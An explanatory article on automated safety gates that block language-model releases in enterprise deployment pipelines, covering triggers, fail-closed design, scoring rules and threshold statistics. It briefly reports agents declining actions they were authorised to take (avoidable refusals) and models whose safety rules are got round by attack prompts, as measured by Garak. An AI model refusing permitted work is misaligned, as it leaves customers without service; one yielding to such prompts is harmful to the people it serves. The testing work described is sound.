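# Automated pass-fail safety gates in enterprise model deployment pipelines

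## What a safety gate is and where it sits in a deployment pipeline

A safety gate is an automatic check that stops a new or changed AI model from reaching users unless its test results meet a rule the company set beforehand. Companies build these gates into the deployment pipeline, the chain of automated steps that carries a change from a developer's computer to the running service. The practice comes from ordinary software, where a program that fails its tests is not released. It is harder to apply to language models, because the same question can produce different answers on different runs and nobody can list every acceptable answer in advance.

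### From software tests to model gates

Under continuous integration, developers merge small changes into one shared body of code, the main branch, and every change triggers automated tests. Continuous Delivery's *Continuous Integration* gives a rule of thumb for whether a team works this way: all its engineers push code to the main branch daily, every commit (a saved change) triggers the tests, and the team typically repairs a broken build within ten minutes. Continuous delivery keeps the software ready for release at any time but leaves the release itself to a person. Under continuous deployment, as O'Reilly's *Continuous Deployment* defines it, every commit that reaches the main branch also goes live, "provided all quality gates are green". No person makes the final decision, so whether a merged change reaches the public depends only on the gates.

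Pass-fail checks of this sort are decades old. According to Agile Alliance, Microsoft ran a daily "build and smoke test" on Windows NT 3.0 in the 1990s, when a daily cycle was considered extreme. A smoke test is a quick check that a program starts and does its basic work. Extreme Programming, a method for running software projects, included continuous integration among its core practices in 1998.

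Machine learning needed its own version because a model's behaviour comes from data as well as code. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) sets out 28 tests and monitoring needs drawn from Google's experience, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. One infrastructure test describes the simplest form of model gate, in which an automated system "must either bless the model or veto it" before a newly trained model receives real traffic. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting it, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team with 6 points for data, 5 for model development, 5 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring scores 1, which on the rubric's scale means possible "serious holes in reliability".

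Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found no test that more than 80% of them had implemented. The teams that tested new models on a small share of traffic mostly did so because their release software made it easy. One team without such software had done it once and found the process so painful that they would never repeat it. The rubric is also dated, since it mainly addresses models that companies train in-house to predict things like ad clicks. Only a few of its items (privacy controls on data, a test of how the model treats different groups of people) touch on what companies now mean by safety.

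### What moves through the pipeline

A hypothetical bank's app includes an assistant for customers. The assistant answers questions about accounts, cards and loans, looks things up in the bank's policy documents, and can use two tools, one that freezes a card and one that opens a dispute over a payment. The bank rents the underlying language model from a provider, which has just announced a new version.

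The bank tests and releases what engineers call an artifact, which consists of the provider's model version, the prompt (the bank's standing instructions to the model), the tools, the retrieval data (here the policy documents) and the settings. A change to any of these makes a new artifact, even if the model stays the same.

Many companies track artifacts in a model registry, a catalogue of versions with their test results, history and approval status. AWS's *Model Registration Deployment with Model Registry* describes one that also lets a company define the stages a model passes through. Moving an artifact from one stage to the next, for example from testing to live use, is called promotion. In the ready-made projects that AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* covers, changing a version's status to "Approved" starts its deployment, and later changing it to "Rejected" deploys the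 latest version that is still approved. A person can set the status by hand, or a pipeline step can set it from an evaluation result. In the second case, the gate's result takes effect through the registry entry.

The results come from an evaluation suite, the stored set of test inputs and scoring rules that a gate runs. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASPER* that one failed test reliably means a fault in ordinary software, but not in a language model. A new version can do better overall and still miss cases that the old one got right, so a gate usually looks at failure rates over groups of related cases. The bank's suite has 800 cases in four groups of 200, and its rule allows at most two failures in any group.

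### What "safety" covers in a company

The bank's four groups are harmful advice, leaked personal data, actions the customer did not authorise, and breaches of policy or law. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks, gives similar examples: a financial assistant that makes up policy terms, a medical assistant that invents dosage guidance, and a model that seems to follow its safety rules until an attacker's wording gets round them. The risks are greater when a model can take actions. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes a bank that hands loan approval to an agent (a model that carries out steps with tools), which brings security and compliance risks into the rest of the bank's processes.

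Existing tests cover little of what a safety gate needs to check. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests addressed security, privacy, policy compliance, performance or resilience. A regulated firm may well do better, but a team that connects its existing tests to a gate will probably have a gate that checks function, and will still need to write the safety tests.

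### What makes a check a gate

A gate is an automatic check whose failure stops a change from moving to the next stage of deployment. The company sets the rule before it sees the results, and the block holds without anyone having to act. Releasing the change anyway requires an override, which is a recorded decision by someone at the company.

A dashboard may show the same failure rates as a gate, but someone has to notice a bad number and act on it. A runtime filter blocks individual outputs. It can catch a reply that contains another customer's account number, but it leaves the model version that wrote the reply in service. The filter is itself part of the release, so changes to it should go through the gate too. In a human review, a person reads the results and decides by judgement, which is slower but can account for problems that no rule covers. An audit checks whether the company followed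 its own procedures and the law, often long after the release, and does not directly control the pipeline.

### What sets a gate running

Muse and colleagues call for rerunning the tests after changes to the underlying model, the prompts, the model's settings, the surrounding code, external tools, or the filters on inputs and outputs. Even one new sentence in the bank's prompt, asking the assistant to be more helpful about lost cards, could make it more likely to freeze them.

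The provider's changes are harder to gate because they can arrive with no change in the company's own code. Microsoft's *model versions*, a documentation page for its cloud service, describes three update policies that let a customer postpone a new version but not refuse it indefinitely. A deployment can switch automatically when a new version becomes the default, switch when its current version expires, or stay on its current version until the provider retires it, and then stop working. Microsoft promises at least two weeks' notice of a new default for OpenAI's models.

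Providers sometimes change models without notice. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented an identifier that customers could pin (fix in place), and only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. The name "deepseek-chat" has been in use since May 2024, while the model behind it has gone through several versions. Providers can also change routing or safety classifiers without changing the model's weights.

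How often this breaks a customer's application is less clear. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report that a database function written by Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model passed every test one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next, which they interpret as a possible sign of a silent change. They ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the result equally well. Their proposal, which does not depend on this one case, is that customers should have their own "compatibility gates" to hold back a provider's update until it passes tests written for the application.

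*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the usual advice, which is to pin the model version where possible and rerun the suite after any model update. With the version pinned, the bank adopts a new one only when an engineer commits a change to the bank's configuration, and that change goes through the same gates as any other. If the provider changes the model silently, the change reaches live use without passing the gates, which is a reason to run the suite on a schedule as well.

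### The four positions

At the invented bank, an engineer edits the line that names the model version and asks to merge the change. The gate that runs before the merge has to be quick. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) measured about six extra seconds for each test added in a marketing assistant. At that rate, running the bank's 800 cases one after another would take 80 minutes, so this gate runs only 40, which take about four minutes. These catch crude faults, such as a model that adds friendly explanation to its card tool instructions, so the tool cannot read them. The new version passes this gate.

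Before promotion, the full suite runs against the whole artifact in a staging environment, a private copy of the live service. The new version fails five of the 200 cases on unauthorised actions because it freezes customers' cards when they only ask how freezing works. The gate blocks promotion, and the old version keeps serving customers. The team rewrites part of the prompt, which creates a new artifact, so all 800 cases run again, and one fails.

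A comparison with the old version helps at this stage. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, proposes a simple measure of drift, the probability $D$ that one version and the next treat the same request differently. A team estimates it from its stored test cases:

$$D \approx \frac{m}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, and $m$ is the number in which the two versions choose different types of outcome (answer, decline, pass to a human, or act). If the bank's two versions choose differently in 24 of the 800 cases, the estimate of $D$ is 0.03, and the team knows which 24 cases to read. These differences are not a failure in themselves, since some may be improvements. $D$ does not count changes of content within a type, such as when both versions answer a question about a fee but quote different amounts.

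**A gate can run during a shadow test or canary release.** Test environments never match live use exactly, and some defects appear only in live use. In a shadow test, the new version runs on live inputs while users see only the old version's outputs. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, an account of changes made in 2025, reports that over 75% of the company's critical online uses of machine learning have shadow tests. The bank must first disconnect the shadow copy's tools, or the copy would freeze real cards. The bank also learns less from long conversations, because from the second message on, the customer is replying to the old version.

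A canary release then gives the new version to a small share of users. Google's *Canarying Releases* shows that a defect that breaks 20% of requests causes an overall error rate of 1% if the canary receives 5% of traffic. Suppose the bank has 20,000 conversations a day and the new version misquotes a fee in 2% of them. A 5% canary exposes 20 customers a day to the mistake instead of 400. The pipeline compares the canary with the users still on the old version, and pauses or reverses the release if the canary does markedly worse. A response with an invented fee looks successful and produces no error code, so the bank has to score a sample of the conversations themselves.

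A gate can also work as **automatic rollback in live use**, where measurements continue after full release and a bad enough reading returns the service to the previous version. *Canary Release*, an article on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, credits the company IMVU with pioneering this under the name "cluster immune system". Uber lists error rates, response times and processor use as triggers for rollback during its gradual releases. These are signs of a broken service and would not reveal bad advice, so the bank adds another trigger, the share of card freezes that customers reverse within minutes. This gate acts only after the fault has affected some customers, and it needs an older version to return to, which may not exist after an unannounced change by the provider.

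### False blocks and false passes

A gate can block an acceptable version (a false block) or pass an unacceptable one (a false pass). Suppose the bank's staff read the five failed cases about card freezes and find that the customers had asked for a freeze, and that whoever wrote the cases had recorded the wrong expected result. The gate has then blocked an acceptable version, and the bank stays on an older model, perhaps with faults that the new one had fixed, while the provider's retirement date approaches. A false pass would occur if no case in the suite asked about repaying a fixed-rate loan early and the new version stated a charge that does not exist. Customers would then make decisions based on that charge. Google describes the same trade-off for canary releases, where overly strict criteria for acceptable behaviour flag good releases and overly loose criteria miss bad ones.

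Identifying a false block or a false pass requires a standard of "acceptable" that is separate from the gate's own verdict, and companies do not always have one. Maiorano's gate blocked two of 38 runs, both because only half of the answers that needed a source gave one. Maiorano calculates that conventional software tests alone would have let both through, but counts them as severe failures by the gate's own thresholds. The study therefore shows that conventional tests miss what this gate measures, but not how many of the 38 verdicts were right. To find that out, somebody has to read the outputs or wait for complaints. False blocks tend to be found first because the engineer whose release is blocked has a strong reason to investigate.

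## How checks are wired in and combined into one verdict

A gate works the same way in all four positions. An event starts a job, which runs the suite against a fixed artifact and scores the outputs. A rule then turns the scores into a verdict that the deployment system acts on. The two choices that matter most for safety are what happens when a step breaks and how the rule combines many scores into one verdict.

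### From an event to an exit code

Red Hat publishes a working example of an evaluation job that uses EvalHub, its service for evaluating language models. The job starts when a developer asks to merge a change to the model folder, the prompts folder or the evaluation's configuration file. It first checks whether EvalHub is reachable, then submits the evaluation and waits up to an hour for the result.

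Each step reports its result through an exit code, the number a program returns when it stops. Zero means success, any other number means failure, and the pipeline halts at the first failure. On GitHub, the result appears beside the proposed change as a status check. A failed check prevents the merge only if an administrator has marked it as required. Later in the pipeline, the verdict often goes to the model registry instead, where it sets the model version's approval status.

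The list of triggers limits what the gate can catch. If the invented bank copied Red Hat's three triggers, changes to its card tools or policy documents could go live untested. An unannounced change by the provider could also go untested, because it touches no file. The bank therefore lists all five parts of its artifact as triggers and adds a nightly run.

The job has to freeze the artifact before the suite starts. Otherwise, someone could edit the prompt halfway through an 80-minute run, and the verdict would cover a mixture of two versions. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a "release manifest" that lists the exact versions of the prompt, model, tools and scoring instructions that go live together. If the release goes wrong, the company rolls them all back together. A model change forced by the provider also gets a new manifest and a new round of tests.

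The suite then runs with stand-ins for the real tools, so that a test doesn't freeze a real customer's card. Song warns against stand-ins that play back recorded replies in a fixed order. If a new prompt leads the model to look up the card before the account, rather than after, the model receives the wrong reply and fails for a reason unrelated to safety. Stand-ins that choose each reply based on the content of the request avoid this problem.

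Scoring comes next. Ordinary code can check anything with a definite answer, such as whether the assistant called the freeze tool. A judge (a language model that scores another model's outputs) handles the rest, and makes errors of its own. For the bank, the whole arrangement fits in a short file, given here in pseudocode:

```
start when:   model version, prompt, tools, policy documents
              or settings change; also every night
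freeze:       exact versions of all five parts
run:          800 cases in staging, with stand-in card tools
time limit:   2 hours
block if:     more than 2 failures in any group of 200
              or any failure in a case marked "critical"
              or any case without a score
on error:     block
report to:    required status check "safety-gate"
```

The thresholds can also be stored outside the file. In Red Hat's example, the file only names a stored collection of tests and thresholds, so a change to the collection takes effect everywhere without a change to the file. This lets a company raise a threshold for twenty teams at once, but it also lets someone lower one without proposing a change that colleagues would review. An article by Red Hat (2026) on these collections shows a one-line request that raises the overall threshold from 55 to 60, and the same kind of request could lower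 it. A company that stores its thresholds this way needs to control who can edit them.

### Failing closed and failing open

When a gate cannot run, it either blocks the release (fails closed) or lets it through (fails open). In Red Hat's example, a health check makes the pipeline fail closed when EvalHub is unreachable. Few teams would choose a safety gate that fails open, but they can build one by accident with several ordinary designs.

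One mistake is to treat a finished test as a passed one. Red Hat's *Evaluate LLMs with EvalHub*, the product's official documentation, lists a job's state (completed, failed, partially failed and so on) separately from its pass-fail result. "Completed" means the tests ran to the end, whatever the scores. A script that checks only the state could release a model that missed every threshold.

A missing verdict can also let a build continue. *Gates and verdicts*, documentation for the agent-building toolkit Mastra, includes a sample script that stops the build if the verdict equals "failed". The toolkit produces no verdict when a run contains only measurements and no requirements, so if an engineer accidentally deletes the requirements, the build continues. A script that required the verdict to equal "passed" would stop the build.

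Missing measurements are harder to notice. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, a companion to the study of the marketing assistant, scores a release with a weighted average over whichever measures are present:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} w_i m_i}{\sum_{i \in P} w_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the score on measure $i$, between 0 and 1, $w_i$ is its weight, and $P$ is the set of measures that returned a result. In one of the paper's sets of weights, policy compliance gets 0.25 of the total. Suppose a release scores 0.40 on policy and 0.90 on everything else. Its average is 0.775. If the policy check crashes, policy drops out of both sums and the average rises to 0.90. Maiorano lists missing measures beside the score and blocks policy violations separately, but the block helps only if it counts a missing result as a violation. One of the study's own measures, answer relevance, came back empty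 in every run and dropped out of the scores.

When a grader cannot reach a conclusion, Song counts the case as a failure under a safety rule. Under a quality rule, the team leaves the case out of the calculation and reports it separately. This seems sensible, because a missing quality score does little harm, while a missing safety score may hide a fault that the gate is meant to catch.

A gate that fails closed can also delay urgent fixes. If the company that supplies the bank's judge has an outage, the bank needs an override to release anything new, even a fix for a fault that is hurting customers. It can still return to the previous version, which has already passed. A gate that fails open avoids the delay but creates a worse problem, because it gives an engineer with a deadline an incentive to break the gate to get a release through.

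### Floors, comparisons and blocking cases

The simplest rule is an absolute floor, such as the bank's limit of two failures in any group. The requirement is clear to everyone and stays the same from release to release, but it doesn't catch a decline that stays above the floor. Maiorano's marketing assistant completed about 92–95% of its test tasks before the study began, and the floor was 80%, so a release could drop twelve percentage points and still pass.

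A rule of "no worse than the current version" catches such a decline. If the bank's old version leaks personal data in none of 200 cases and the new one leaks it in two, the new version clears the floor but fails the comparison. However, a new version can pass the comparison with every fault the current one has. The comparison also needs some tolerance, because two runs of the same model can give different scores. If each release may be one point worse than the last, ten releases can lose ten points without being blocked.

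The two rules can also conflict in the other direction. Suppose the bank adds harder loan cases, and the old version fails six of them while the new one fails four. The comparison passes the new version, but the floor blocks it, which leaves the worse version in service. A company that requires both rules has to decide in advance what to do in this situation.

Some failures are serious enough that a single one should block a release. Song requires a perfect score on safety rules. The suite runs each case three to five times, and the case passes only if every run passes, so improvements elsewhere cannot make up for a leak. But a single badly written case can then stop every release, as the bank's mislabelled card-freeze cases would have done if the bank had marked them critical. Song reduces this risk by checking every safety rule with code rather than a judge.

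Strict safety rules also reward a model for doing nothing, since an assistant that never freezes a card will never freeze one without permission. Song therefore also counts and limits avoidable refusals, where the agent had the evidence and authority to act but declined or passed the matter to a human. The bank would need test cases in which the customer clearly asks for a freeze and the assistant must carry it out.

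### Every requirement, or one weighted score

When a suite measures several things, the rule can require each score to meet its own threshold, or it can combine the scores into a weighted average so that strength in one offsets weakness in another. Red Hat's article on collections takes the second approach. In its example, a general-purpose assistant misses two of six thresholds, on graduate-level science and competition mathematics, but passes because its overall score of 61.4 is above the required 55. A good argument for this approach is that the assistant will not need to do competition mathematics, so missing that threshold should not block it.

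However, the arithmetic in the example is wrong. The six scores and weights that Red Hat prints give a weighted average of 51.9, so the model should fail. A reader who saw only the overall score could not notice the error, which is a practical reason to report every component.

Letting a high score on one test offset a low score on another is much harder to defend for safety, since better instruction-following doesn't help a customer whose data has leaked. A later article by Red Hat (2026) applies a stricter rule to the same service, failing a run if it misses any single threshold or the overall one. Its example includes Garak, a tool that sends a model hostile prompts and reports the share that succeed. A model that scores 89% and 92% on two reasoning tests still fails because 22% of the attacks succeed, above the limit of 15%.

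The official documentation describes the overall verdict only as a weighted average compared with a threshold, which matches the June article and not the July one. A team that relies on EvalHub should check which rule its version applies, most reliably by submitting a model that it knows will miss one threshold. The same test would catch a measure scored in the wrong direction. EvalHub treats higher scores as better unless the configuration states otherwise. If a team forgets to mark attack success as a measure where lower is better, a model with an 80% attack success rate passes the 15% threshold, and one with a 5% rate fails.

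Maiorano's harness ranks candidates by a weighted score but blocks policy violations regardless of the score. To test the gate, Maiorano damaged the prompts of a support-ticket routing system in two ways on each of two ticket sets, with 60 tickets per run. The gate blocked all four damaged versions. On the customer-support tickets, one damaged prompt lowered policy compliance from 97% to 88% but raised correct routing from 28% to 35% and successful workflows from 27% to 30%, gains that could have offset much of the compliance loss in a weighted score.

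These results support the separate block on policy, but they do not show that the gate distinguishes good releases from bad ones. All four candidates were deliberately made bad, so a gate that blocked everything would have had the same results. Taken literally, a ban on any policy violation would also have blocked the undamaged prompt, which produced violations in two of its 60 tickets.

### Averages and subgroups

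Even a single measure can produce different verdicts depending on how the gate summarises the scores. Letta, another maker of agent software, gives the example of three answers that score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Their average is 0.80, but if an answer needs 0.7 to count as acceptable, the share of acceptable answers is two in three, or 0.667. A gate with a threshold of 0.75 passes the model on the average and fails it on the share. The average suits a measure like completeness because it gives credit for partly good answers. For safety, the share of acceptable answers is usually the better choice, because an excellent refusal in one conversation does not make up for a harmful answer in another.

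An overall failure rate can still hide a concentration of failures in one group. Suppose the bank's new version fails eight of 800 cases, and all eight failures are leaks of personal data. A rule that allows 1% of all cases to fail would pass this version. The bank's actual rule applies the 1% limit to each group of 200 cases, so the third leak blocks the version.

Song makes the same point with invented numbers. A company's agent approves product reviews for publication, and an engineer edits its prompt so that it sends fewer angry reviews to a human. The pass rate over 200 cases rises from 91% to 95.5%. (Song prints 93.5%, but the rows of the table add up to 191 passes.) But among the 20 reviews that contain personal data, the agent now publishes three that it should have sent to a human. The edit would pass a threshold on the overall rate but fail a rule applied to each group.

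The groups also need careful design. After a second edit, Song's agent passes 39 of 40 cases in a group that mixes rules requiring a 95% pass rate with rules requiring 100%. Whether the one failure should block depends on which kind of rule it broke, and the group total doesn't show this. Smaller groups would show it, but each would have fewer cases and so give a less certain result.

### Two verdicts or three

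A gate with only two verdicts has to pass or fail every release, even when the test result is doubtful. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, adds a third verdict, "manual". Its gate deploys a release if the suite passes and the tests cover enough of the agent, blocks it if the suite fails, and sends it to a person if the result is inconclusive or the coverage is too low. A release that fails the suite with low coverage meets the conditions for both "block" and "manual", so "block" should take priority.

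The effect of a third verdict depends on what the pipeline does with it. In *AgentAssay*, the release waits for a person. Mastra's toolkit has a middle verdict, "scored", for models that meet every hard requirement but miss at least one threshold. Its sample script prints a warning for these models and continues. A team using that script with toxicity set as a threshold rather than a hard requirement would therefore release models that missed the toxicity threshold, with only a warning in the log.

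If most releases fall between pass and fail and wait for a person to decide, the automatic gate becomes a human review supported by a test report. A third verdict works best when it is rare and someone has time to investigate.

### Maiorano's 38 runs

Maiorano's study of the marketing assistant records, run by run, the verdicts of a gate that could promote a build, hold it or roll it back. The gate promoted a build only if it met all five thresholds, and rolled it back if any measure fell below 70% of its threshold. Anything in between went on hold for the engineers to examine. The assistant used eight specialised agents and was in internal use before launch. For four weeks, every merge to the main branch started the tests, and the main suite grew from 59 to 133 cases over more than 20 internal releases.

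| Measure | Needed for promotion | Rollback below | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success: tests completed without a recorded problem | 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Research context: follow-up questions in which the assistant kept track of the conversation | 90% | 63% | 100% |
| Latency: time within which 95% of responses arrived | under 15 seconds | none given | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety: hostile and borderline requests handled correctly | 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
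| Evidence coverage: answers needing a source that gave one | 80% | 56% | 50–100% |

The gate promoted 36 runs, held none and rolled back the first two, in which task success was 100% but evidence coverage was 50%. Maiorano recalculated the verdicts with parts of the gate removed. Without evidence coverage, the gate would have promoted all 38 runs, while removing the safety measure changed no verdicts. Maiorano concludes that evidence coverage is the main sign of a severe regression, and that the gate can detect such regressions early while releases stay fast.

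Task success, context, latency and safety never missed their thresholds, so a gate that checked only evidence coverage would have given the same 38 verdicts. The case for checking evidence coverage rests on two consecutive failed runs with identical scores, which may well be one fault measured twice. Maiorano treats these failures as confirmation that the 56% rollback line for evidence coverage is in the right place, but any line from 51% to 80% would have given the same verdicts, because no run scored between 50% and 86%.

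The safety results are even less informative. All nine runs of the 59-case suite scored 97%, and all eight runs of the 106-case suite scored 96%. No build did noticeably worse on safety than another over the four weeks, so the study cannot show whether the gate would have caught one that did. The rollback threshold is surprisingly low. A build that handled only 67% of the safety tests correctly would go on hold, the same verdict as a build at 94%. A hold stops the release but leaves the decision about a badly broken build to whoever reviews it. A company that copied this design would do better to set a separate and much higher rollback threshold for safety.

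The published pseudocode wrongly treats a low number as bad for every measure, including latency, where low is good. A gate that followed it literally would have promoted none of the 38 runs, because all of them responded in under 15 seconds. The reported verdicts show that the real gate did not work this way, but a team that copied the pseudocode would have to correct it.

Maiorano also reports that no promoted build led to a rollback in later runs. This is weak evidence, because the later runs used the same gate and the assistant had no outside customers who might have found what the gate missed. The study covers one system, and its developer chose the measures, set the thresholds and analysed the results. Maiorano accepts much of this and claims only that the design worked for this application, not that it beats other methods.

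### Default safeguards at Uber

A single team can tune five thresholds by hand, but Uber has thousands of models in production, and its teams retrain many of them daily or weekly. In the first half of 2025, Uber rolled out safeguards for these models, building some into its central platform, Michelangelo, and leaving the rest to the teams that own the models.

At Uber, every model gets data-quality checks, monitoring of the service's speed and availability, and a gradual release with automatic rollback by default. Teams can add unit tests, deeper evaluation on stored data, and more elaborate shadow tests. The standard shadow test compares the predictions of the new and old versions, and needs no setup for the uses it supports. Teams with complicated business rules can write their own comparison instead. Uber planned to have shadow tests for all critical online uses by the end of 2025.

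The division makes sense for a company of this size. The platform's engineers can recognize a broken service for any model, but only the team that built a fare-prediction model knows which fare errors matter. The division also makes the safeguards easy to use, which Breck and colleagues found mattered at Google too.

Uber combines four measures into a readiness score for each family of models: the share of production models evaluated in the last 30 days, the share of deployments that had a shadow test, unit test coverage, and the share of production models with active monitoring and alerts. All four measure whether safeguards are in place. A model evaluated last week counts towards the score even if it performed badly. A separate system, Model Excellence Scores, tracks accuracy and drift. The readiness score is useful for finding teams that have skipped a step, but using it as a release rule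 would be a mistake because a bad model that had completed every step would pass.

By mid-2025, over 75% of Uber's critical models had reached at least the level the company calls "Intermediate". Uber reports that it now finds regressions within hours that once went unnoticed for days, but it gives no count of bad releases stopped or missed. The safeguards were built mainly for models that make numerical predictions, where a shift in the inputs or outputs is a useful warning. In October 2025, Uber was still extending the system to measure qualities of generative AI such as policy compliance and the rate of invented answers. A gate for the bank's assistant would have to measure these from the start.

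## How to set a threshold and how many tests it needs

The invented bank's rule allows two failures in any group of 200 cases. Choosing that number involves three questions, which are easier to answer one at a time. How often can the assistant fail before the harm is unacceptable? What are the consequences of releasing a bad version, compared with holding back a good one? What test result is good enough evidence? The bank can use statistics to answer only the third question and has to judge the first two for itself.

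### What failure rate is tolerable

A failure rate is easier to judge as a number of people affected. Suppose 1,000 of the bank's 20,000 daily conversations are about cards. If the assistant freezes a card without permission in 0.5% of them, that affects five customers a day, and staff can reverse the freeze when they call. At 3%, it affects 30. The bank might accept five a day but not 30. It might not accept even one leak of personal data a day, which over 20,000 conversations means a rate below 0.005%.

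Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's purpose. The article gives no numbers, so each company has to choose and defend its own.

### Weighing a false pass against a false block

Let $\pi$ be the probability, after testing, that a version is unacceptable. Releasing it has an expected cost of $\pi C_{\text{pass}}$, where $C_{\text{pass}}$ is the cost of a false pass. Blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-\pi) C_{\text{block}}$, where $C_{\text{block}}$ is the cost of a false block. Releasing is the cheaper choice when

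$$\pi \le \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{pass}} + C_{\text{block}}}$$

*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same rule for approving a factory process. Suppose a false block costs the bank $10,000 in delay and staff time, and a false pass costs $150,000 in compensation, phone calls and an emergency rollback. The bank should release a version only if the chance that it is unacceptable is at most 10/160, or 6.25%.

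To get that probability from a test result, the bank also needs an idea of how often bad versions turn up. Suppose one new version in five is bad, that bad versions freeze cards wrongly in 3% of cases, and that acceptable ones do so in 0.5%. For one group of 200 cases, the results work out as follows:

| Failures in 200 cases | Chance of this result for an acceptable version | Chance of this result for a bad version | Probability that the version is bad |
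|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 36.9% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 8.8% | 26% |

The chance of a bad version is just within the 6.25% limit after two failures and far outside it after three, so these figures lead to the bank's actual rule of allowing two. If a false pass cost $300,000, the limit would fall to 3.2% and the bank should allow only one failure. It should also allow only one if half of all new versions were bad, because two failures would then mean a 19% chance of a bad version. The figures are rough, since real versions aren't simply good or bad and the costs are guesses, but they are enough to show whether allowing two failures is about right or badly wrong. To calculate them, the bank also has to write down its assumptions.

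Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same reasoning to calculate how many tests are needed. For example, a regulator might consider releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and start out thinking the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model fails 1% of tests and a safe one fails 0.5%, the regulator needs 915 tests without a failure. If both rates are a tenth as high, the regulator needs 9,204.

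The bank also has four groups, and a version must pass all of them. An acceptable version that fails 0.5% of cases in every group has a 92% chance of passing any one group but only a 72% chance of passing all four, so the gate would block more than a quarter of such versions. Each group the bank adds raises the share blocked, even if the versions are no worse.

*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates what happens when a model must pass every one of a set of benchmarks. In one example, ten of a team's 500 candidate models are good. Each of 12 benchmarks passes a bad model 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time. If the benchmarks' errors are mildly correlated (0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1), a model that passes all 12 has a 94% chance of being good, and the team loses 38% of its good models. If the correlation is 0.4, a model that passes has only a 62% chance of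 being good, because the benchmarks tend to miss the same faults.

These results are calculated from assumed values, and a bank that tests one new version at a time is in a better position than a team looking for ten good models among 500. Correlation still matters, though, because four groups of test cases that all miss the same kind of fault give much less protection than four groups that miss different kinds. A company can only detect this overlap by checking which known bad versions each group misses.

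### How far a score can be from the true rate

A test suite is a sample, so a model's score can be better or worse than its true failure rate. If a model fails a fraction $p$ of all the cases it could meet, and the gate allows $c$ failures in $n$ independent tests, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With 100 tests and a bar of 95%, a model can fail up to 5 tests and still pass, so $c$ is 5. A model with a true failure rate of 8% passes about 18% of the time, while one with a true rate of 3% is blocked about 8% of the time. A model exactly at the limit, with a true rate of 5%, passes 62% of the time.

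If a company can tolerate a 5% failure rate but wants a model at that rate to pass no more than one time in 20, it can allow only one failure in 100 tests. That means setting the bar at 99%, not 95%. But a 99% bar would also block a model with a 3% failure rate about 80% of the time. With a fixed number of tests, the company can reduce false passes only by accepting more false blocks. More tests reduce both. With 1,000 tests and a bar of 95%, the gate would pass a model with an 8% failure rate less than one time in 1,000, and would block the 3% model less than one time in 1,000.

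### Runs with no failures

When a run has no failures, the formula reduces to $(1-p)^n$, the chance that a model with failure rate $p$ passes all $n$ tests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, this chance must be 5% or less. That takes 299 tests for a rate below 1% and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, a run of $n$ tests with no failures rules out rates above about $3/n$.

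The bank's groups are too small for claims of this kind. If all 200 cases pass, the bank can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. If two fail, which the rule allows, the true rate could be as high as 3.1%. To show that fewer than 0.005% of conversations leak personal data, the bank would need about 60,000 tests without a failure, which would take 100 hours at the six seconds per test that Maiorano measured. For harm this rare, it makes more sense to rely on safeguards such as access controls, which keep other customers' records out of the model's reach, than on test results.

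Published test suites have the same limits. Kaur looked at eight, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven have enough prompts to show that a harm rate is below 1%, but none has enough to show that it is below 0.1%. Kaur argues against dismissing such suites, since a run of 520 prompts with no failures is real evidence against a harm rate of 1%. That run shows almost nothing about a harm that appears once in 10,000 prompts.

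All these numbers assume that the tests are independent, but test writers often produce many variations on one idea. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of variations on each idea and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. If the bank's staff wrote 200 cases as ten variations on each of 20 situations, and the correlation is 0.1, the 200 cases provide about as much information as 105 independent ones.

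### A score of 81.3% against a bar of 85%

*Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services* (De Jesus, 2026) describes a gate that came out of work with one of the world's five largest banks. It appears on the website of Langfuse, whose testing software the gate uses, so it is a vendor's account of its own product. The gate tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 150 questions about companies' financial filings and required 85% of the numerical answers to be right. The model got 122 right (81.3%) and failed.

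The 95% confidence interval for that score is about 74% to 87%, which includes the threshold. A model that truly gets 85% of such questions right would score 81.3% or lower about 13% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the model's true accuracy is below the threshold, although De Jesus presents it as a fault caught before release.

Blocking the model may still have been the right decision. If a model has to prove that it meets the standard, 81.3% is too low, and it would need to score about 90% on 150 questions. But the gate only compares the average with 85%, so a model that scored 86% would have passed on equally weak evidence. If the interval were reported beside the verdict, reviewers could see that more questions could change the result. With roughly 400 questions and the same score, the 85% threshold would have been outside the interval.

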